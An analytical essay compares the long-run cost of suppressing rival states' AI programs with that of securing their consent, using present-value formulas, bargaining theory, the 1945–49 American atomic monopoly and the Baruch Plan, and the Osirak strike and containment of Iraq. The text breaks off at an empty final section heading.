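# The cost of suppressing rival AI programs indefinitely, compared with securing their consent

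## Suppression, consent and how to compare their costs

A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) and wants no rival to catch up has two broad options. It can stop other states' programs without their agreement, or it can negotiate terms on which they hold back. Governments have tried both with nuclear weapons since 1945. Since 2022, the United States has also restricted China's access to compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI. The choice matters more if developers reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to have it might want to remain the only one, which would take effort and resources every year.

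In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks people who favour racing what the United States would do if it built human-level AI a year or two before China. China would then know that it was possible and could copy or steal much of the method. Branwen's options include mass hacking of Chinese programs, air strikes approved by the United Nations, sharing or licensing the technology to buy China off, and simply enjoying a year of very fast growth. Branwen doubts that advocates of a race have chosen among these, or that a government would carry out the choice if they had. The parallel is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb. Bombing Moscow at once, as the mathematician John von Neumann suggested, might in theory have kept the American monopoly, but no government was going to do it.

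### Terms

Suppression here means stopping another state's program without its agreement, through sanctions, export controls, sabotage, strikes or hostile surveillance. Acquiescence is the other state's choice not to build, evade or retaliate, whatever its motive. Consent is acquiescence given by agreement in return for something, so a state that holds back only out of fear, even for decades, has acquiesced but not consented.

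Spaniel (2019) models bargaining between a state that could build nuclear weapons and an opponent that wants to prevent it, and shows that either threats or concessions can lead to restraint. If the opponent's threat of preventive war is credible, the state expects an attack and does not build. It also does not build if the weapons are expensive enough, even without a threat. Between these two cases, the opponent offers concessions that match the value of the program, and the state accepts them immediately. Restraint through fear can seem to cost nothing because no money changes hands, but a leader in AI that relies on it has to maintain the forces and the visible willingness to use them that make the threat believable.

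### What each course costs

A leader that counts only its defence budget will underestimate the cost of suppressing a rival. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, the political scientist Andrew Coe (2012) sorted the costs of containing Iraq after 1991 into military, economic, humanitarian, diplomatic, political and security costs. He listed the forces kept in the region, lost trade and investment, the impoverishment of ordinary Iraqis, constant negotiation to hold the sanctions coalition together, and the terrorism that the American military presence helped to provoke. Few of these appear in a defence budget.

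Suppressing a rival's AI program also risks retaliation and, in the extreme case, war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to expect caution between them, one being that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it thought its rival was close to a decisive strategic advantage (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination).

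To secure consent, the leader may have to pay rivals, share technology or accept limits on its own program. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Any such pact needs verification, meaning checks that the inspected state accepts and that show whether it is keeping its word. Inspectors' salaries are a minor expense. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the main problem is that access that proves compliance can also show an enemy where to strike. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the same problem in data centres, where a monitor checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a state can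 mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks lie.

Spending less on verification also means that the deal must offer a state more to keep it from cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps to a deal if its expected loss from being caught cheating is at least as large as its expected gain from arming. Suppose a secret program has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period and costs nothing to run. If the other side detects a failed attempt one time in ten, the deal must offer the state a surplus worth about 53% of what success would bring it. If the other side detects nine in ten, 11% is enough.

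Finally, an agreement still requires some coercion, or residual enforcement, against cheats and holdouts (states that never join or later leave). In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage proposes escalating penalties for breaking AI safety rules, from cutting off chip supplies or disabling chips remotely, through tariffs and embargoes, to the threat of military action. He expects some actors to stay outside any regime. The cost of enforcement depends on how many do. In a 2015 paper on the nuclear regime, Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers could manage to coerce a few states only because most others complied voluntarily.

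### The comparison as arithmetic

Both courses produce bills that may never stop, so the comparison needs present value, the sum today that is worth as much as a stream of future costs. Let *s* be next year's suppression bill, *g* the rate at which it grows each year, and *r* the yearly discount rate, the rate at which the leader marks down a cost for each year it lies ahead. If suppression goes on for ever and *g* is smaller than *r*, then

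present value of suppression = *s* / (*r* − *g*)

If suppression costs $10 billion a year and the discount rate is 5%, the present value of suppressing indefinitely is $200 billion. If the annual cost grows at 3% a year, the present value is $500 billion, and at 4% it is $1 trillion. At 5% or more, the total is infinite, because each year's cost, even after discounting, is at least as large as the last. Ten years at a flat $10 billion have a present value of only $77 billion, so a leader who expects the rival's government to fall, or the technology to lose its importance, can reasonably reach a very different conclusion from one who expects neither.

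For an agreement the corresponding sum is

present value of an agreement = *U* + *t* / *r* + (*v* + *e*) / (*r* − *g′*)

Here *U* is a one-off payment at the start, *t* the yearly transfers, *v* the yearly cost of verification, *e* the yearly cost of residual enforcement, and *g′* the rate at which *v* and *e* grow. Again, *g′* must be smaller than *r* for the total to be finite; an agreement that needs ever more policing can be as ruinous as suppression. If the leader limits its own program, *t* also includes the yearly value of what it forgoes. The formula may understate the cost of consent because it holds *t* constant. If the forgone benefits of AI grow at least as fast as the discount rate, the cost of consent is not finite either.

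Both suppression and an agreement could fail. Let *h* be the yearly chance that suppression fails and *L* the resulting loss, and let *h′* and *L′* be the same quantities for the agreement. The leader should add *hL* / *r* to the cost of suppression and *h′L′* / *r* to the cost of the agreement. (This assumes a constant risk. It also lets failure recur, which introduces little error when the risk is small relative to *r*.) These terms can easily exceed the other costs. If a rival's success would cost the leader $1 trillion, one percentage point of extra yearly risk adds $10 billion a year in expected losses, as much as the entire suppression bill in the example. Two analysts who agree on every budget figure can therefore disagree about which course costs less because one of them thinks inspections are more reliable than sabotage.

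Rearranging gives the value of acquiescence, *V*, the most a leading state would rationally pay for others' restraint:

*V* = *s* / (*r* − *g*) − (*v* + *e*) / (*r* − *g′*) + (*hL* − *h′L′*) / *r*

The leader gains from a deal if *U* + *t* / *r* is less than *V*. Suppose suppression costs $10 billion in the first year, verification and enforcement together cost $3 billion, both costs grow at 2% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the risks of failure are equal. *V* is then about $233 billion, enough to fund a flat transfer of $11.7 billion a year forever. So the leader could sensibly pay its rival more each year than suppression costs in the first year, because the transfer stays flat while the cost of suppression grows.

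### Why there is usually room for a deal

*V* is the most the leader will offer. The rival has a minimum it will accept, and a deal requires that minimum to be below *V*. The standard reason to expect such a gap comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which states A and B dispute something divisible, represented as the interval from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than fighting, and the width of that range is exactly the sum of the two sides' costs. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100, and each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning the whole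 sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each side at least $31.

The same reasoning applies to sanctions and sabotage, which hurt both the target and the state that uses them, so each side should be willing to give something up to avoid them. The prospect of suppression is therefore part of what makes a deal attractive, which is a problem for anyone who hopes consent can replace coercion altogether. Bas and Coe found in their 2018 model of nuclear programs that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without it. They also found that a state close to success gets better terms than one just starting, so a state that expects a better offer later may refuse an early one and keep building.

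Fearon's result assumes that the stake is divisible, that neither side likes to gamble, and that both recognise there is a true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Even when these assumptions hold, secrecy can make bargaining fail, because a state with private knowledge of its strength has a motive to exaggerate it. Japan in 1904 could not have shown Russia how it planned to win without making victory less likely. A government that wants better terms in exchange for restraint has the same motive to overstate its AI program's progress.

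The leader may also have no interest in a deal. Daley points out that a state which expects a large lead to become a durable monopoly has little reason to join even a modest monitoring scheme, and that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Such a leader values the benefits it would forgo under a deal at more than *V*.

### The commitment problem

A bargain that suits both sides today can still fail if one of them would later gain by breaking it and no authority exists to stop it. This is the commitment problem. Fearon's central case is a shift in power. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is *p*<sub>1</sub> now and will rise to *p*<sub>2</sub> next period. A would like to promise moderation, but once it is stronger it will demand whatever its new strength allows. B attacks now if

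*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)²

where *δ*, a number below 1, is the weight that each side puts on the next period relative to the present one. Say *δ* is 0.95, A's chance of victory will rise from 50% to 80%, and a year's control of everything in dispute counts as 1, so that control for ever is worth 20. Let war cost B 2. An immediate attack is worth 8 to B. If B waits, and A concedes everything in the first year as a sweetener, B still ends up with only 2.9. What moves B to attack is the peace it would have to accept later, even if it has no fear of invasion.

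With AI, each side has reason to doubt the other's promises. A laggard could take the payments and then attempt a breakout, completing the forbidden program before others can stop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States, as the leading state, could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Breaking such a pledge might do the United States serious harm today but very little once AI has multiplied its power, and the people who gave the pledge may change their minds or leave office. An aggressive leading state could also feign restraint until it no longer needed to.

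Researchers disagree about how much this rules out. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that the United States and China would both do better to cooperate than to race, but that no realistic commitment can change their incentives when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic, and more persuasive on this point. An adversary may doubt that total dominance is possible, that the United States will reach it, or that Washington would abuse it. A promise then only has to reduce the adversary's fear enough that it doesn't start a war. History gives some support to both views. The Allies offered Hitler no serious terms, largely because they thought no deal with him could be enforced. But *Fighting rather than bargaining* observes that long conflicts that analysts attribute to mistrust often end in negotiated settlements. Paying in instalments also helps, because a leader that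 pays yearly can stop paying, which is a reason to prefer *t* to *U*.

### When peace costs more than war

Fearon assumes that peace costs nothing, but Coe objects that it is often costly. Guarding against a rival year after year destroys wealth, as fighting does. If peace is expected to cost more than war, no division of what remains under peace can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. War can then follow even if power does not shift suddenly and neither side misjudges the other.

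He built his model for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In it, the United States can contain Iraq at a yearly cost or go to war, and Iraq would cheat on any agreement that came without containment. Under these assumptions, war follows if, and only if, containment costs the two countries more than war would. The underlying cause is still a commitment problem, since neither containment nor war would be needed if Iraq could bind itself to an agreement. But the yearly cost of containment determines which of the two the leader chooses. If that cost grows as fast as the discount rate, any war with a finite cost will look cheaper, provided the leader believes that victory would end the matter and that the occupation would not bring a new yearly cost.

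War is a much less attractive way to escape the cost of suppression when the rival has nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade even if only the attacker has advanced AI, and that it can resist coercion over its truly vital interests. If he is right, a leader facing China cannot count on a short war to end suppression costs that have grown too large.

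## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. It could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation, and informed people knew that this would not last. Washington could try to stop the Soviet program by force or bargain over it while the monopoly held. It offered a bargain, Moscow refused, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

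### The case for force

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) was writing *The Atomic Bomb* when he learned of the bombing of Nagasaki. He would have preferred an international authority with the sole right to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium and enough troops to protect both. He thought this Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to pool its arms. Alternatively, the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist that every country disarm unless it joined a close military alliance with Washington. Russell called this "less desirable" but still better than the destruction of civilised life. He thought that if it took one or two wars, they would be short and America would win them. He doubted that the American government would follow this course, because he thought it had too much respect for international justice.

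Russell proposed threatening war, and at first he expected the threat to work. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds from Russell's statements in these years that until 1947 he wanted war only if Moscow rejected international control, which he thought it probably would not do. In a 1947 speech Russell called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way if the rest of the world was ready to fight over the issue. Then communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Moscow kept refusing the American plan for control. In March Russell offered no opinion on whether the Soviets would comply. By May he was writing in a private letter that he did not think they would yield without war, but he still supported the threat. He told an interviewer in 1959 that one cannot threaten without being prepared to have one's bluff called.

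This change of mind weakened his case more than he seems to have noticed. Let *q* be the chance that Moscow gives in, *W* the cost of the war that follows if it does not, and *B* the cost of living with a Soviet bomb. Leaving aside the cost of holding Moscow to its word afterwards, an ultimatum is worth issuing if

(1 − *q*)*W* < *B*

If *q*, the chance that the Soviet Union yields, is 80%, the ultimatum is worth issuing even when a war would be almost five times as bad as living with a Soviet bomb. If *q* is 20%, it is worth issuing only when a war would be at most 1.25 times as bad. By 1948, Russell's case for the ultimatum depended on a war doing relatively little harm.

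Other advocates relied less on Moscow giving way. Burnham (1947), in *The Struggle for the World*, saw only two real alternatives, communist conquest of the world or a democratic world order led by the United States and backed by atomic weapons. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a more practical argument among air force officers. One general said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Air power theorists believed that no defence against bombers was complete and that bombing was much more likely to succeed if the United States attacked first.

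### Einstein's objection

Albert Einstein wanted world government as much as Russell did. *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) traces their 1947 disagreement over the roles of the United States and the Soviet Union and over what to do immediately. Russell wrote to Einstein that November that frightening Russia was the only hope of peace, and a slender one.

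Einstein argued against preventive war by describing what would follow a victory. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, quotes the passage, which probably comes from *A Policy for Survival* (1948), a statement that Einstein signed with seven other scientists. According to the passage, no military leader had suggested that the United States could force a surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia that would bring heavy losses. Even a victory with the fewest possible losses would leave Western Europe in a worse state than defeated Germany was then, and the United States would have to rebuild it and police the Soviet Union "for generations".

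Russell had treated the war as a one-time cost. Einstein added a yearly cost, which could cancel the saving from a short war. Russell did not really dispute that the commitment would be long. In a talk in November 1948, he said that the Western alliance had to impose itself on the world and stay uniquely powerful until the world had been "educated into a unified sanity". He gave no date for that and did not estimate the cost.

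### What the bombs could do

Both arguments depended on how much damage the American arsenal could inflict. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives very low totals for the first three years. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher totals.

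| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

America had a handful of bombs when Russell wrote that it could enforce disarmament everywhere. By either count of the stockpile, more than half of what it held in 1949 was added that year, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

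The American military did not study closely what such an arsenal would achieve until the monopoly was almost over. In May 1949 six officers, two from each service, reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on TROJAN, the war plan then in force. The plan called for attacks, mainly with atomic bombs, on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. This committee, under the air force general Hubert Harmon, made the first systematic effort to estimate the destruction and whether it would decide a war. (Perkins lists TROJAN among Pentagon plans for surprise attack, but the committee's papers describe it as a plan for a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States. It is poor evidence that Washington meant to strike first.)

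*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the bombing would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though the Soviets could eventually repair the loss unless further attacks followed. The bombing could kill up to 2.7 million people, about a tenth of the target cities' population, and injure another 4 million. It would not by itself make Moscow surrender or critically weaken the leadership's hold on the country. Most Soviet people would see the bombs as proof that official propaganda about foreign powers was right, and would fight harder.

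These were best-case results, because the committee had been told to assume that every bomb reached its target. A separate study looked at how many would. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the findings but regarded those about morale as informed opinion on a question that nobody could settle. The committee called the advantages of using the bomb early in a war "transcending", because nothing else could damage Soviet war production, particularly of oil, so quickly. But it treated the bomb as one part of a long campaign by all the services, which is much closer to Einstein's picture of such a war than to Russell's.

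The Soviet army was a more immediate problem. American planners thought that in a war in 1949 it might overrun Western Europe, Scandinavia, most of Italy and much of the Middle East within about 90 days. Their estimate left out the effect of atomic bombing, but the committee found that bombing would not seriously impair the initial advance. It would cause fuel shortages that slowed Soviet forces later, but by then they could have reached Paris. An American ultimatum would therefore have endangered the countries it was supposed to protect. Russell knew of this danger. According to *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, an October 1947 press report in the Papers Past newspaper archive, he told an Amsterdam audience that Soviet troops would occupy the western part of the continent if war came after Russia had a store of bombs. If the committee was right, Soviet troops could have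 done this even before Russia had any bombs.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, expected the United States to have a lead of three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their estimate was close, but it did not become the general expectation. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) reports that the Soviet test came earlier than Americans expected and caused great alarm. A government that planned to strike just before the monopoly ended would have needed to know when that would be. In late 1947 Russell said that only one side would have atomic bombs if the West forced the issue "in the next year or two". If the West had waited the full two years, the Soviet Union would already have tested one.

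### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. Only the authority could produce dangerous quantities of bomb material or do research on atomic explosives. States could use research reactors and do other harmless work under licence.

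International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could run plants, any other plant an inspector found would be a violation, and the inspector would not have to work out whether it served a peaceful purpose. But Baruch wanted the Authority's plants spread around the world, so each would stand on some country's soil. He estimated that a state that seized one could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

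Because there would be so little warning, Baruch insisted on swift and certain punishment. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a penalty, and he wanted no veto for a state that broke its promise not to build atomic weapons. This demand was largely his own. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the recommendations of the report he was building on, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a State Department study from earlier that year.

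The plan would take effect in stages. States would first agree on a charter. The Authority would then organise itself, survey the world's uranium and send in inspectors, while the United States handed over information and control step by step. The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones they had only once the whole system was working, with punishments in place.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, his treaty would have banned the possession, production and use of atomic weapons first, added measures to ensure that states obeyed only afterwards, and kept the veto. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported that the proposal also covered destroying existing bombs.

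Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States kept its bombs, whereas Gromyko asked the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building their own. The commission approved the American terms on 30 December, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

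### Why Moscow refused

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. Soviet diplomats argued that no negotiation could be fair while one side could coerce the other with its bombs.

They may also have had a military reason, since inspectors with free access and a survey of every uranium deposit would have learned a great deal about Soviet industry. American planners badly wanted such information. Even in 1949, the Harmon committee had little reliable information on the size and location of Soviet military stockpiles. Coe and Vaynman describe the risk that inspections would reveal targets, which was especially high when only one side had the bomb.

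Historians who doubt that any terms would have worked point to the crash program Stalin launched in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway sees careful attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations in Stalin's cables with Molotov, but no sign that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. They wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, so they needed an alternative that sounded reasonable. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Carnegie Endowment agrees, but it describes Stalin as close to having a bomb, when at the end of 1946 he was still more than two and a half years away.

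The opposing view puts more of the blame on the terms. The history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first bombs were built, calls the veto clause "onerous" and presents it as Baruch's most important change. Einstein, in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), complained that Washington had made only a conditional offer, on terms Moscow was determined to reject, and could then blame the Russians for the failure. The United States had also never renounced using the bomb first as an ordinary weapon, which made other countries more afraid. The Soviet position also shifted somewhat. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether, and a month later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But the proposal placed the inspectors within the Security Council system,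 where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Holloway's reading is more convincing. Washington could have offered to stop making bombs during the talks, a small sacrifice when it had about ten, and it could have compromised on the veto. Either step might have reduced Soviet suspicion, but American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. Stalin would have been giving up his program in return for a promise that the United States could break much faster than he could catch up. Baruch said that before a country gave up a winning weapon "it must have more than words to reassure it". He was explaining American caution, but a country that did not yet have the weapon had even more reason to ask for reassurance. The commitment problem was worst for the weaker side, and better drafting could not have solved it.

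### A monopoly with an end date

The United States had an enormous lead in bombs, but until late in the period that lead was not enough to stop a large state's program. It had only a few bombs when the Soviet effort was young and perhaps most vulnerable to threats, and it did not build a substantial arsenal until the effort was succeeding. If it had attacked in 1946, it would have needed to defeat the Soviet army largely by conventional means. A government with the first superhuman AI system could have a similar problem if it needed years to turn the system into usable military power.

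The expected end of the monopoly also affected what each side should have accepted in a bargain. Stalin could expect to do better by waiting, as Bas and Coe's model predicts for a state nearing a weapon. Waiting reduced the value of the American monopoly. If being the only nuclear power brings a benefit of 1 each year and the discount rate is 5%, a permanent monopoly is worth 20, but one that will end in four years is worth about 3.5. A state that expects its monopoly to last only four more years should therefore be willing to trade it for less than a fifth of the value of a permanent one. If it wrongly expects eight years, it will value the monopoly at about 6.5 and may hold out for almost twice as much as it should.

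On this reasoning, the United States should have offered generous terms in 1946. It had few bombs to give up, and a lasting ban on Soviet weapons would have been worth far more to it than its three remaining years of monopoly. But a generous offer could have produced a deal only if Stalin was willing to forgo the bomb in return, and the best Soviet evidence indicates that he was not.

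## Twelve years of sanctions, inspections and air patrols in Iraq

Iraq was a much weaker target than the Soviet Union and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981. After driving Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies spent twelve years trying to keep Iraq from rearming, then invaded in 2003. Three economists estimated what it would have cost to continue those efforts instead of invading, so this case provides figures for the cost of indefinite suppression.

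### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Israel had already tried diplomacy, sabotage and the assassination of scientists, without stopping the project.

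The Osirak reactor was a poor route to a bomb. Even a sophisticated plutonium weapon needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) collects estimates of what the reactor could have made in a year: 1 kilogram according to the CIA, 2 according to the Iraqis and 8 according to Israel. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and France could have cut off the fuel if they noticed a diversion. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without the technicians noticing.

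After the raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and put him to work on a bomb. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraqi scientists worked to enrich uranium elsewhere. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

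*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that Israel's 1981 raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Whether Iraq had a program before the raid depends partly on what counts as one. Reiter says that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, though he relies on a defector whose honesty other insiders disputed. Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025), describes the early effort as "both directionless and disorganized".

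Defenders of the raid on Osirak point out that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the attack delayed Iraq's program by up to 15 years. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett argued that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, which it did not master in time. Reiter replies that inspectors would have stopped plutonium production at the reactor anyway, and that in 1991 Iraq still had not solved the problems of designing a weapon. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime strikes delayed programs, but only modestly.

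Reiter is more convincing about the reactor than about what would have happened without the raid. Iraq later deceived the inspectors, but at sites they did not visit, where cheating was far easier than in front of French staff. Saddam might still have started a secret program in the 1980s if Osirak had survived. It seems fairly clear, though, that a strike that took little effort made the next round of suppression much harder. The American bombing of 1991 missed large parts of the hidden program, as the Arms Control Association points out, and inspectors on the ground had to destroy the rest.

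### Containment after 1991

The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. After the war, the Security Council set eight conditions for lifting them, and inspectors began looking for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Warships intercepted smugglers in the Gulf. American, British and, at first, French aircraft enforced no-fly zones in the north and south of the country.

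The patrols became a small war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Deployment* (2000) reported that American and allied pilots had flown more than 200,000 sorties in the south by mid-2000, with "no end in sight". In the north, they used more than 1,000 weapons against over 240 targets between December 1998 and November 1999, according to the magazine's *Northern Watch*. Most flights were uneventful, and a senior officer quoted in the magazine's *Legacy of the Air Blockades* said that pilots were mostly "just boring holes in the sky" and got less useful training than at home.

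The United States sometimes had to reinforce its standing force. Davis, Murphy and Topel (2006), in *War in Iraq versus Containment*, recount that when Iraqi troops massed near Kuwait in October 1994, the United States raised its forces in the region to about 60,000 and sent another 350 aircraft. It made a similar deployment two years later. In November 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors, and in December the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The American part of the operation took more than 40,000 troops, 300 aircraft and 40 ships, but Iraq still kept the inspectors out until November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely.

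Support abroad was weakening by then. France left the northern patrols in 1996 and the southern ones in December 1998, and Arab publics increasingly resented the American bases. Specialists on sanctions had also turned against them. In *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq*, Cortright and Lopez (1999) argued that the sanctions had already achieved their aims and that the continuing harm to Iraqis and to the United Nations far outweighed the gains. *Were Sanctions Worth the Price?* (In These Times) recalls that, around 2000, hawks thought the sanctions weak and the left condemned them as cruel.

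### The price of continuing

Davis and colleagues estimated what continuing containment would cost the United States, based on what people could reasonably have known in early 2003. They circulated a first version shortly before the invasion. Containment required about 28,000 troops, 30 ships and 200 aircraft. Official budgets recorded only the extra spending on operations, leaving out basic pay and ordinary wear on equipment, so the researchers calculated the full cost in two ways.

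For the first estimate, they multiplied 28,164 personnel by $226,000 each to get $6.4 billion a year. They added $4.7 billion for operating costs and depreciation on about $58 billion of equipment and interest on the money tied up in it, plus $0.2 billion for munitions, for a total of $11.3 billion. For the second, they took the full yearly cost of an average 30-ship force, about $10 billion, and scaled it up to $17.8 billion to cover the army and air force. They saw no strong reason to prefer either figure and used the average, $14.54 billion, or about 4% of the American defence budget.

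To estimate how long containment would last, they assumed a 3% chance each year that the regime would peacefully give way to a harmless one, so it would survive another 33 years on average. They called this optimistic because Saddam's sons were ready to succeed him, and North Korea had remained just as hostile after power passed from father to son. They discounted future costs at 2% a year, roughly what the American government paid to borrow after inflation.

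The bill for a given year comes due only if the regime is still there. After *i* years the chance of that is 0.97<sup>*i*</sup>, and a dollar spent then is worth 1/1.02<sup>*i*</sup> dollars now. The present value, in billions of dollars, is therefore

14.54 × [1 + (0.97/1.02) + (0.97/1.02)² + …]

Each term is about 95% of the one before. The series in brackets adds up to 1.02/0.05, or 20.4, and 14.54 × 20.4 is about 297. In the present-value formula used earlier, the 3% chance of regime change has the same effect as a cost that falls by 3% a year.

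The cost depends heavily on the chance that the regime ends in any given year. It falls to $212 billion if that chance is 5% and rises to $371 billion if it is 2%. If the regime were certain to last forever, the cost would be about $742 billion. A leader suppressing AI programs might find it harder to count on a change of government ending the need for suppression, since a new government in the rival state could want advanced AI just as much as the old one.

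Davis and colleagues also varied the yearly bill. Counting forces based outside the region raises the total to $395 billion. Allowing for some ships and aircraft that the United States would have kept near the Gulf even with a friendly Iraq lowers it to $198 billion. They held the yearly bill constant, an assumption that is harder to defend because allies were leaving. Growth of 2% a year would raise the $297 billion total to about $485 billion.

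### Adding the risks

So far the estimate assumes that containment always works. The paper then adds four things that could go wrong: a costly show of force to make Iraq comply, a limited war, a major terrorist attack that Iraq made more likely, and a full-scale war to remove the regime.

| | No added risks | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show of force, chance per year | 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
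| Limited war, chance per year | 0 | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Terrorist attack, added chance per year | 0 | 0 | 2 points | 5 points |
| Full-scale war, chance within ten years | 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Present value of containment | $297 billion | $346 billion | $441 billion | $705 billion |

The events also cost more as the scenarios become more pessimistic. A show of force costs $13 billion in the optimistic scenario and $26 billion in the others. A terrorist attack costs $100 billion in the middle scenario and $250 billion in the pessimistic one.

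In Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War*, the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper serious work but very much doubted that Saddam's survival would raise the yearly risk of a major attack by 4 percentage points. The paper uses that figure in an illustration. Four per cent of $100 billion is $4 billion a year, and dividing by 0.05 (the discount rate plus the chance of regime change) gives a present value of $80 billion. The combined scenarios use other numbers, but Cowen's doubt applies to them as well. In the pessimistic case, terrorism adds $12.5 billion a year, nearly as much as the entire military force. Leaving terrorism out lowers the total by about $220 billion. If invading Iraq made terrorism more likely, as many people argued at the time, the adjustment should lower the total rather than raise it.

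The possibility of a later, worse war had a similar effect. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, argued that fighting Saddam after he had nuclear weapons would be far worse than fighting him immediately. Davis and colleagues calculated that if a later war would cost twice as much as an immediate one, containment was more expensive once the chance of a later war within ten years exceeded 25%. If it would cost five times as much, the threshold was 8%, which nobody could reliably distinguish from 3%.

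### Forecast and outcome

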